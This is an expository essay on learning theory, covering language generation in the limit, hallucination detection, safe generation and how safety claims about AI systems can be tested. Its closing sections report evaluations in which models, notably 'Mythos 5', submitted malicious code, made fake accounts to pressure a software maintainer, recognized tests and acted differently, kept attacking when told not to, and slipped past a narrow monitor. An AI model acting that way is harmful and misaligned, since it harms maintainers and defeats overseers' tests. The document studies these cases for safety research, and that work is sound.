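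In Gold's setting, a learner can achieve consistency with breadth only for identifiable collections. Suppose that from some point on, the strings a learner could output are exactly the unseen strings of the target. Together with the data, these strings make up the target. A second learner could then identify the target by comparing this set with each language on the list, checking more strings at each step, and guessing the first language that agrees. If the learner is a program, the argument also requires a way to tell whether a generator can ever output a given string. Kalavasis and colleagues show that this is possible for a large class of generators, including those that predict one word or word-fragment at a time. If the learner also sees strings labelled as incorrect, it can achieve both consistency and breadth for every countable collection.

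Kleinberg and Wei proposed a less demanding goal. They list the target's strings in some order and, for each *n*, measure the share of the first *n* that the learner outputs at some time. The *lower density* is the lowest level to which this share keeps returning as *n* grows. Kleinberg and Wei's learner achieves a lower density of one half for every countable collection, according to *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026). No learner can guarantee more, because it is not allowed to output strings that the demon has already shown, and the demon can show every second string first. A learner can therefore always cover half of the language over the whole run, but having every remaining string available at once is as hard as identifying the language.

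### Learners that forget and learners that keep making mistakes

These learners remember all the data. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner can generate from any countable collection while remembering only the current example. The result requires that the learner output an infinite set of strings instead of a single string, and that the demon repeat no example infinitely often.

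One rule that works uses a fixed ordering of all strings. When the *n*th string *x* appears, the learner starts with the set of all strings and goes through the first *n* languages. If a language contains *x* and shares infinitely many strings with the current set, the learner keeps only the shared strings. The learner can produce a wrong output only if it skips the target language, which requires *x* to lie in a finite intersection of the target with some earlier languages on the list. There are finitely many such intersections, so only finitely many examples lead to a wrong output.

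A learner that forgets its examples can guarantee less coverage. For a collection of five languages, the best guarantee without memory is that the output set infinitely often makes up at least one sixth of the target. Remembering the last million examples doesn't improve this, because an adversary can separate the informative examples with long stretches of uninformative ones. Letting the learner keep one example of its choice raises the guarantee to one third, keeping two raises it to one half, and keeping three raises it to the whole target.

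Panigrahi and colleagues let the learner make mistakes forever, as long as their share of all outputs stays below some limit in the long run. This helps even if the share must tend to zero. In one example, the whole numbers are divided into blocks of one, two, three numbers and so on, and the collection contains every set that lacks at most one number from each block. A demon can force infinitely many mistakes by leaving out the learner's first output from each block, because he eventually has to show the rest of the block and the learner must then move to another. But the learner can keep mistakes rare by choosing larger and larger untouched blocks and outputting many different numbers from each, since at most one of them is wrong.

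Panigrahi and colleagues also prove that the permitted rate of mistakes creates a strict hierarchy. For every rate above zero, some collection allows generation at that rate but not at any lower rate. All these collections are uncountable, because every countable collection allows generation with finitely many mistakes.

### Detecting hallucinations

Even if a language model can't be prevented from making false statements, a program might be able to detect whether it makes any. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) let the target K be the set of true statements and G the set of statements the model can produce. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. A detector reads a text for K and can check whether any given string belongs to G or to any language on the list. For every K in the collection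 and every G, it must settle on the correct answer to whether the model hallucinates.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that such a detector exists if and only if the collection is identifiable from text. If some learner can identify K, the detector takes the learner's current guess and checks more and more strings for one that belongs to G but not to the guessed language. Once the guess is correct, the detector eventually finds any false statement in G.

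For the converse, suppose a detector exists. A learner runs a copy of it for every language on the list, treating that language as the output of a model. The learner guesses the first language that contains all the data so far and for which the detector currently reports no hallucinations. If a language lacks a string of K, the data eventually rule it out. If a language contains all of K and other strings too, it always fits the data, but the detector eventually reports hallucinations. The learner therefore settles on K.

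Karbasi and colleagues say, as an example, that no detector exists when the possible languages are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on. This is a mistake, because that collection is identifiable. A correct example is the collection containing the set of all numbers and, for each *m*, the set of all numbers except *m*, with a model that can output every number. The same demon as before withholds a number until the detector reports a hallucination, then shows it and withholds another. Every number eventually appears, so the model never hallucinates, but the detector reports a hallucination infinitely often.

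Labelled errors make the problem easy. Suppose the detector receives every string, each labelled true or false. It can report "no hallucinations" until it receives a string labelled false that the model can produce, and "hallucinations" from then on. This is the bold ornithologist's method, which needs at most one mind change and doesn't use the list of languages. As with Gold's informant, the labels lower the grade of "every statement in G is true", from Pi-2 on a text to Pi-1.

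Karbasi and colleagues see this result as theoretical support for training language models on human feedback. The support is limited because the theorem assumes that every false statement the model could make eventually gets a label. People who label a sample of a model's outputs may never reach some of its false statements, and the detector could then wrongly report "no hallucinations" forever. The definition of hallucination is also strict, since a single false statement counts as much as a million. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying detectors that test only whether the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold.

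### Avoiding harmful strings

There are correct sentences that a model shouldn't produce. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) adds a language H of harmful strings, which may overlap with the target K. The demon picks K from one known countable collection and H from another. He shows every string of K with the label 1 and every string of H with the label 0, in any order. A string in both languages eventually appears with both labels.

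The learner *safely generates* if, from some point on, it outputs only unseen strings that belong to K but not to H. If there are only finitely many such strings, or none, it must settle on a special symbol meaning that it has nothing safe to output. The labels are less informative than an informant's because they never show that a string is harmless. A string of K may turn out to be harmful at any later time.

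Anastasopoulos and colleagues first prove that no learner can always identify the safe part of K. In their example, K is the set of all integers. The harmful strings are 0, the positive even numbers, and either all the negative numbers or only those down to some limit. Whenever the learner guesses the limit, the demon shows the next negative number as harmful.

The main theorem states that safe generation is at least as hard as identification. The proof uses a safe generator to compare languages. To test whether a language A lies inside a language B, the learner treats A as the target and B as harmful, then checks whether the generator's output belongs to A but not to B. Guessing too large a language is the only obstacle to identification, and a learner that can make these comparisons could avoid it by putting smaller languages first. But the proof assumes that there is a time after which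 every comparison is correct, and with infinitely many languages there may be no such time. It therefore doesn't establish that safe generation and identification are equally hard for each particular collection.

A demon can still prove the more important point, that no learner safely generates for every pair of collections. Let the target be either the set of all numbers or, for some *n*, the even numbers together with the numbers up to *n*. Let the harmful strings be either all even numbers or, for some *n*, the multiples of 4 together with the even numbers up to *n*. The demon proceeds as follows:

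1. He picks an *n* larger than every number shown so far. He shows every number up to *n* as part of the target and every even number up to *n* as harmful.
2. He continues as if both languages were the ones for this *n*, until the learner outputs an unseen even number. The learner must do so eventually, because all the odd numbers in this target have appeared and the only new safe strings are even numbers that aren't multiples of 4.
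3. He returns to step 1 with a larger *n*.

Every number eventually appears as an example of the target language, and every even number also appears as an example of the harmful language. The safe strings are therefore the odd numbers, but the learner outputs even numbers infinitely often. Without the harmful language, the learner could have output only even numbers and always been correct.

Some restrictions make safe generation possible. If both collections are identifiable, an ideal learner can settle on K and H and work out which strings are safe. Anastasopoulos and colleagues argue that a program may still fail, because no program can always decide whether K contains anything outside H. However, a program that can check membership could settle that question in the limit by assuming there is nothing safe until it finds something. The harder requirement is to output the special symbol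 when there are only finitely many safe strings, because whether there are infinitely many is in general a Pi-2 question, which no program can always settle in the limit.

Safe generation is also possible if every possible target has infinitely many strings outside every possible harmful language, even if neither collection is identifiable. The learner takes the last critical language for the target and removes from it all strings in the first language on the harmful list that contains every harmful example so far. Eventually the critical language lies inside K and the removed language contains H, so the remaining strings are safe.

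The demon above wins because the learner is uncertain about what is harmful as well as about the target. Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that an overly generous definition of harm can make the task intractable, but this uncertainty seems to be the real cause. If the learner knows H exactly, such as all strings that contain the word "bomb", it can discard the harmful examples and use Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm on the rest. This works however large H is, as long as infinitely many safe strings remain.

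### Time, probability and the order of examples

Generation in the limit sets no bound on how long a learner may take before all its outputs are valid. For example, the collection of all sets that lack only finitely many numbers is countable, so generation is possible, and a learner can succeed by outputting larger and larger numbers. But the demon can leave the learner's first million outputs out of the target, and the target will still belong to the collection. *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) makes the same point for any finite number of steps, and therefore studies how well a learner can do when that number is fixed.

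For a finite collection, Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a bound on the number of strings the learner must see, and it depends only on the collection. Some groups of languages in the collection may have only finitely many strings in common. Once the learner has seen more strings than any such group shares, the languages that fit the data must have infinitely many strings in common, and the learner can output those.

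For an infinite list, an ideal learner can apply this method to longer and longer initial parts of the list as it sees more examples. The number of distinct examples it needs then depends on the target but not on the order of the examples. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) reports a proof by Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju that a learner can't always achieve this if it can only ask whether a given string belongs to a given language. Even simple classes of formal languages can require more examples than any computable bound, according to Anastasopoulos and colleagues' summary, in *Language Generation*, of work by Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025).

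Kalavasis and colleagues prove their negative results for random samples, and Karbasi and colleagues say that their results on detection carry over too, so the demon's power to choose the order of examples doesn't make the negative results irrelevant to real training data. In these versions the learner must succeed for every distribution over the target's strings, so it doesn't know in advance how rare an informative string might be. Kalavasis and colleagues also study how fast the probability of error falls, but the constants in their bounds depend on the unknown distribution, so the bounds can't be used to calculate how many samples are enough.

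Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem uses no probabilities, so they argue that the essential reason generation is tractable need not be the statistical regularities of language. The theorem supports this for generation in the limit. It doesn't explain how a language model can produce mostly correct sentences after finite training, since a learner that satisfies the theorem may get its first million sentences wrong.

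## Will an AI system ever misbehave? Safety claims as inductive problems

Before releasing an AI system, developers usually give it test tasks and check whether it misbehaves, for example by deleting a user's files without permission. If an evaluator writes 1 for each task in which the system commits a particular misbehaviour X and 0 for every other task, the record is the beginning of a data stream, and a claim about the system's safety is a hypothesis about that stream. This assumes that the evaluator recognizes X whenever it happens.

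Computer scientists grade the behaviour of ordinary programs in a similar way. They distinguish *safety* properties, which require that something bad never happens, from *liveness* properties, which require that something good eventually happens. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) credits the exact definitions to Alpern and Schneider. If a program violates a safety property, some finite part of its run proves it, so the safety properties are the closed sets. With a liveness property, any finite run could still be continued to satisfy it. In *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023) say that a property's Borel level indicates how difficult it is to verify, but they don't discuss AI. Grading claims about an AI system's misbehaviour applies the same theorems, but it is not a published result.

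| Claim | Level | What testing can deliver | An assumption that lowers the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system never does X | Pi-1 | Refutation at the first X | If X happens at all, it happens in the first 10,000 tasks (the claim becomes decidable) |
| It does X only finitely often | Sigma-2 | A method that settles on "yes" exactly when the claim is true | If X never stops, it happens in every run of 1,000 tasks (verifiable) |
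| It does X infinitely often | Pi-2 | A method that settles on "no" exactly when the claim is false | The same (refutable) |
| Its rate of doing X tends to zero | Pi-3 | A degree of confidence that tends to 1 exactly when the claim is true | The rate tends to some limit (Pi-2) |

### What a clean test record establishes

When the hypothesis is "the system never does X", the demon of the raven problem is a system that avoids X until the evaluator approves it. A programmer could build one by making it do X only after a certain date. An evaluator can exclude such systems by assuming that every task has the same chance *p* of X, independently of the others. After *n* tests without an X, the evaluator can reject every *p* above about 3/*n* at the 95% level, because a system with a higher *p* would have done X at least once with at least 95% probability.

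After 10,000 clean tests, *p* could still be nearly 0.0003. A system that handles a million tasks a day would then do X about 300 times a day. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that rare failures can add up in this way to a substantial risk, so near-perfect alignment may not be good enough.

Assuming a constant chance also removes most of the differences between the four claims. If *p* is zero, X never happens. If *p* is above zero, with probability one X happens infinitely often and its rate tends to *p*. So "only finitely often" and "the rate tends to zero" are true only if X never happens. If the system or its users change over time, some of the claims can be true while others are false. For example, a developer may repair faults as users report them and hope that the reports will eventually stop. This is the Sigma-2 claim that X happens only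 finitely often, and no period without reports proves that the last fault has gone.

Pi-2 claims are more natural for behaviour that we want. Boker and colleagues give the example of a program that must eventually grant every request for a resource. "The system eventually obeys every instruction to shut down" is also Pi-2, and no test can refute it, because the system might still obey later. Adding a deadline, as in "the system obeys every such instruction within ten seconds", gives a Pi-1 claim that is stronger and easier to test.

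The rate of X can tend to zero even if X never stops. A system that does X in tasks 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, for example, does it 1,000 times in the first million tasks. *The Power of Counting Steps in Quantitative Games* (2024) places claims about long-run averages on the second or third Borel level. The level depends on the wording, and "the rate keeps returning arbitrarily close to zero" is only Pi-2. An evaluator who wants a claim that a test can refute could fix both the tolerance and the starting point, as in "from the 10,000th task on, the share of tasks with X never exceeds one in a thousand", which is Pi-1.

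Real computers have finite memory, which in principle lowers all four claims to the bottom of the hierarchy. Suppose a deterministic machine has *N* internal states and receives no input. It must repeat a state within *N* steps, and from then on it loops forever. After 2*N* steps, an observer who knows *N* has seen the whole loop and can decide all four claims with certainty. But a machine with a million bits of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, so no one could watch it for 2*N* steps. An AI system also receives input from users, so it need not settle into a loop.

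### An inspector who has the code

Suppose an inspector has the system's complete code, and the system still receives no input. As with the halting problem, an ideal inspector could answer all four questions immediately. If the inspector is a program that has to work for every system, the questions have the same levels as in the table, but in the arithmetical hierarchy, and none of them has a simpler definition.

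For the claim "never does X", any program can be turned into a system that runs the program in the background and does X if the program stops. An inspector that could always tell whether a system ever does X would therefore solve the halting problem. For the claims about "finitely often" and "infinitely often", the system can be built to do X each time some endless search finds a new item. Whether a search finds only finitely many items is a Sigma-2-complete question.

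For the rate, suppose the system runs infinitely many searches in parallel. Each time search *k* finds a new item, the system does X until the share of tasks with X reaches 1/(*k* + 1), then refrains until the share is close to zero, closer each time. The rate tends to zero exactly when every search finds only finitely many items, and deciding whether that holds is a Pi-3-complete problem.

The table's third column therefore also describes what an inspecting program can achieve by simulating the system. An X does no harm in a simulation, and an inspector who can read the code may also find a proof.

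When users can type whatever they like, the strongest safety claim, that the system never does X, is also the simplest for an inspector. It is still Pi-1, because any violation would occur after finitely many keystrokes. The claim that the system does X only finitely often, whatever users type, is now above every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Suppose users type an endless sequence of numbers, and the system does X after each number as long as the sequence so far passes some computable test. Users can then make X happen infinitely often exactly when some infinite sequence passes the test at every step, and whether such a sequence exists is a Sigma-1-1-complete question.

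### Does Rice's theorem rule out provably safe AI?

In 1953 Henry Rice generalized Turing's theorem. He proved that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it and others don't, then no program can decide for every program whether it has the property. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) treats alignment as such a property and concludes that nobody can verify in general that a highly capable AI is safe.

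Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept the theorem but point out that it concerns an arbitrary AI. Engineers can instead start with components that they have proved safe and combine them in ways that preserve safety. For a neural network that takes *L* bits of input and always finishes, they could in principle check all 2^*L* inputs. It takes less computation to run a judging program on every output and replace anything it rejects with a harmless default. The resulting system is sure to satisfy that program, although someone still has to write one that captures what people want.

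Melo and colleagues warn that this guarantee may no longer hold when a programmer puts the network in a loop to make an agent, since the agent may run forever. They therefore propose forcing every system to stop, for instance with a step counter. They claim that stopping makes alignment decidable, but acknowledge that it doesn't make a system aligned.

Even if a system stops on every input, whether it ever does X can be undecidable. For example, when a user types *n*, a system might run some fixed program for *n* steps and do X if the program has stopped by then. The system always finishes, but deciding whether it ever does X would again solve the halting problem. A single time limit for all inputs makes the question decidable, because the system can read only a limited amount of input before the limit. Melo and colleagues' step counter sets such a limit.

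Gumbau Mezquita replies with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. No program can list all the logical sentences that are true in every finite structure, so checking safety across all possible finite hardware is undecidable even if checking it on one machine is decidable. This problem is Pi-1-complete in the hierarchy, the same grade as "the system never does X". A program can find a counterexample to any sentence that has one, and particular sentences can still be proved.

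For any single system, the question is decidable despite these theorems. Either "safe" or "unsafe" is the right answer, and a program that prints that answer decides the question, although we may not know which program it is. But there may be no proof that the answer is right. For example, a system could search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory and do X if it found one. If the axioms are consistent, the system never does X, but by Gödel's theorem this can't be proved from those axioms. Engineers can choose not to build such a system.

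*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* also argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable ways. Gumbau Mezquita goes further, saying that nobody can certify the safety of a system that can run any program and rewrite itself. A simple counterexample is a computer that runs any program users type, including programs that rewrite themselves, but passes all output through a fixed filter that deletes the letter X. No program can always predict whether a user's program will stop, but the computer certainly never prints an X. Real harms are much harder to filter than a letter because harm is hard to specify and recognize.

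The argument about self-modification has a similar gap. Gumbau Mezquita considers a rule that rewrites programs and turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Rice's theorem implies, under a further condition on programs that never produce output, that no program can decide for every program whether the rule changes that program's safety status. Gumbau Mezquita infers that we can automatically certify a system's continued safety only if the system has stopped changing.

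This doesn't follow. Suppose that "safe" means answering every question with a number above 0, and that a rule produces each new version of a system by adding 1 to all of its answers. The exception is that if the system answers 1 to the first question, the next version answers 0 to everything. The theorem applies to this rule, since a system that always answers 1 becomes unsafe. But a system that always answers 2 becomes one that always answers 3, then 4, and so on. It never stops changing, and a short proof shows that every version is safe.

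Großmann claims that alignment is "not solvable" but concedes that the worst-case theorems don't make every restricted system hard to verify, and uses them only against a general procedure for open-ended conditions. Even for finite systems, verification can take too long. According to *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), checking a policy's safety is coNP-complete, even with some tolerance for error. This is the finite counterpart of a Pi-1 claim. Anyone who has found a harmful input can demonstrate it quickly, but no known method can always quickly confirm that none exists.

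Rice's theorem therefore rules out a regulator who promises a correct verdict on every submitted program. It permits a regulator who rejects every system submitted without a proof of safety, since checking a proof is a routine computation. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that anything able to supervise a general AI must itself be a general AI, which would need its own supervisor. A proof checker is an exception, because it can be a short program. But nobody knows how to write safety proofs for today's large neural networks, or how to state in a formal language most of what they should avoid.

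### Logical induction

Some alignment theorists already use guarantees of convergence in the limit. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, published *Logical Induction*. They asked how a program should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not yet proved or refuted, such as "program 17 never stops".

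Their program, a *logical inductor*, works like a market. Each day it sets prices between 0 and 1 for tickets that pay 1 if a given sentence is true, and the price serves as the sentence's probability. A separate process lists more and more theorems. The inductor must set prices so that no trader with a strategy that a fast program can compute can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. It does this by simulating a growing list of traders and looking each day for prices at which their combined trades can gain almost nothing, whichever undecided sentences turn out to be true.

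Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every sentence converges, to 1 if the sentence is provable and to 0 if it is refutable, and that the limits satisfy the laws of probability. Since a program computes each day's prices, the limits are limit computable, like Putnam's trial-and-error predicates.

The inductor can also learn a pattern before the proofs are available. Suppose a fast program generates an endless series of programs, none of which ever stops. On day *n*, the inductor assigns a probability to the claim that the *n*th program stops within *f*(*n*) steps. These probabilities tend to 0 for any computable function *f*, however fast it grows. Similarly, if none of the programs ever does X, the probability assigned to the *n*th program doing X within *f*(*n*) steps tends to 0.

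For a single safety claim, the bold ornithologist's rule of assuming "never" until an X occurs does better than the inductor in one respect. If a program never does X but the axioms can't prove it, the rule is right from the start, while the inductor's probability for "never" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. But the inductor handles all sentences together and makes their probabilities consistent with one another in the limit. Like most guarantees in the limit, the theorems about it give no useful bound on how long convergence takes.

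Kelly's own theory has reached the same community more directly through *ToL*, a series of notes that one of Kelly's students posted on the forum LessWrong. The notes introduce the topology of learning with the example of someone who records each day whether aliens have contacted Earth. The student suggests using a problem's topological complexity to determine the best success any method could achieve, and then judging actual methods by that standard.

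### What safety evaluators could borrow

An evaluator could first identify the weakest kind of success that would be enough. A company that can withdraw a system within an hour may not need to know that the system will never do X. It may need only a claim with a deadline, such as "our monitor reports every X within a minute", which is refutable if someone eventually discovers the Xs the monitor missed.

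Demons could help evaluators examine a proposed test. An evaluator describes a system that passes the test and misbehaves afterwards, then asks which assumption rules that system out. For a demon that waits for a certain date, the assumption might be that the system can't find out the date. If nobody can name such an assumption, passing the test doesn't guarantee that a system will never misbehave.

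Some alignment researchers already state their assumptions. Großmann describes a proposal called *Guaranteed Safe AI*, which combines a model of the world, a specification of safety and a program that verifies the system against both. Its guarantees are conditional on the model and the specification. A learning theorist would also ask for the grade of each assumption. "These sensors never fail at the same time" is refutable if engineers can check the sensors independently, so they could learn from a simultaneous failure that the guarantee no longer holds. They would get no such warning if the assumption were "The faults will eventually stop", because no finite number of observations can refute it.

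Counting mind changes is useful when withdrawing a certificate is expensive. Suppose a system has at most three faults, and engineers permanently repair each one when it first causes an X. A certifier who declares the system free of faults, and renews the declaration after each repair, will be wrong at most three times. Without a limit on the number of faults, a demon can force any number of withdrawals.

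But the norm is a dangerous guide to when to issue a certificate. "The system never does X" has the same form as "all ravens are black", so a method that certifies the system before running any tests needs at most one mind change. The norm also permits suspending judgement, but it ignores the consequences of each choice, and approving an unsafe system may be far worse than delaying a safe one. Safety evaluators would have to account for those consequences themselves.

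Positive results about success in the limit help a developer who must decide by Friday only with further assumptions, such as a constant chance of X, that determine how many tests are needed. The negative results still matter, because a method guaranteed to give the right answer by Friday would also be guaranteed to give it in the limit. If no method can guarantee the right answer even in the limit, more tests won't help without a new assumption.

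A more serious objection is that a single X may be a catastrophe. Refuting "the system never does X" requires observing an X, and an agent's actions, unlike a learner's conjectures, can be irreversible. Evaluators can instead watch for a less harmful act Y that comes before every X. A system that never does Y never does X, and observing a Y refutes only the claim about Y. This works only if X can't happen without Y.

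In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that no harm resulted (AISI, 2026). The institute's researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). They recorded increasingly serious steps, from investigating an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code. Some models tried to deliver the code without first trying to influence a human reviewer, so a monitor triggered only by attempts to influence reviewers would have missed those attacks.

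### When the system recognizes the test

Simulated scenarios let researchers observe an attack safely, but a safety claim must also cover what the system does outside them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of the simulated runs. Among Anthropic's later models, Opus 5 did so in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. The later models were also much more likely to reason that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say with confidence whether the later models are better aligned or just better at recognizing tests.

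Awareness can also distort results in the other direction, because a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may attack when it otherwise would not. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. The researchers therefore treat its results with caution, but note that the attacks were outside its instructions either way.

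In learning theory's terms, this problem is worse than one with a high Borel level. Two systems could behave identically in every test even though one of them does X when nobody is testing it. They would produce the same data stream, so "the system never does X in use" is not a hypothesis about that stream. It therefore has no grade, and no method can settle it even in the limit. To make tests relevant, an evaluator has to assume some link between testing and use, for instance that the system can't tell them apart.

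Evaluators can look for evidence against that assumption. Järviniemi and colleagues read the models' reasoning and asked them afterwards what the task was for. Mythos 5 identified it as at least partly a test of alignment in 45% of cases, far more often than its reasoning during the task had suggested. But both kinds of evidence come from the models themselves, and the researchers acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify them.

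A model's answers can also be a poor guide to its actions. In another experiment, the researchers restarted Mythos 5 shortly before its attack with an edited summary of its earlier work. As they added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, the model more often said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

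Monitoring the system in actual use gives evaluators the right data stream, but any misbehaviour they observe can do real harm. Tests in simulation avoid that harm but assume that the system behaves the same way in simulation as in use, and a capable system may recognize the test and behave differently. If an inspector can prove a claim about the system's behaviour from its code, neither monitoring nor simulation is needed for that claim, because the proof holds whether or not the system recognizes a test.
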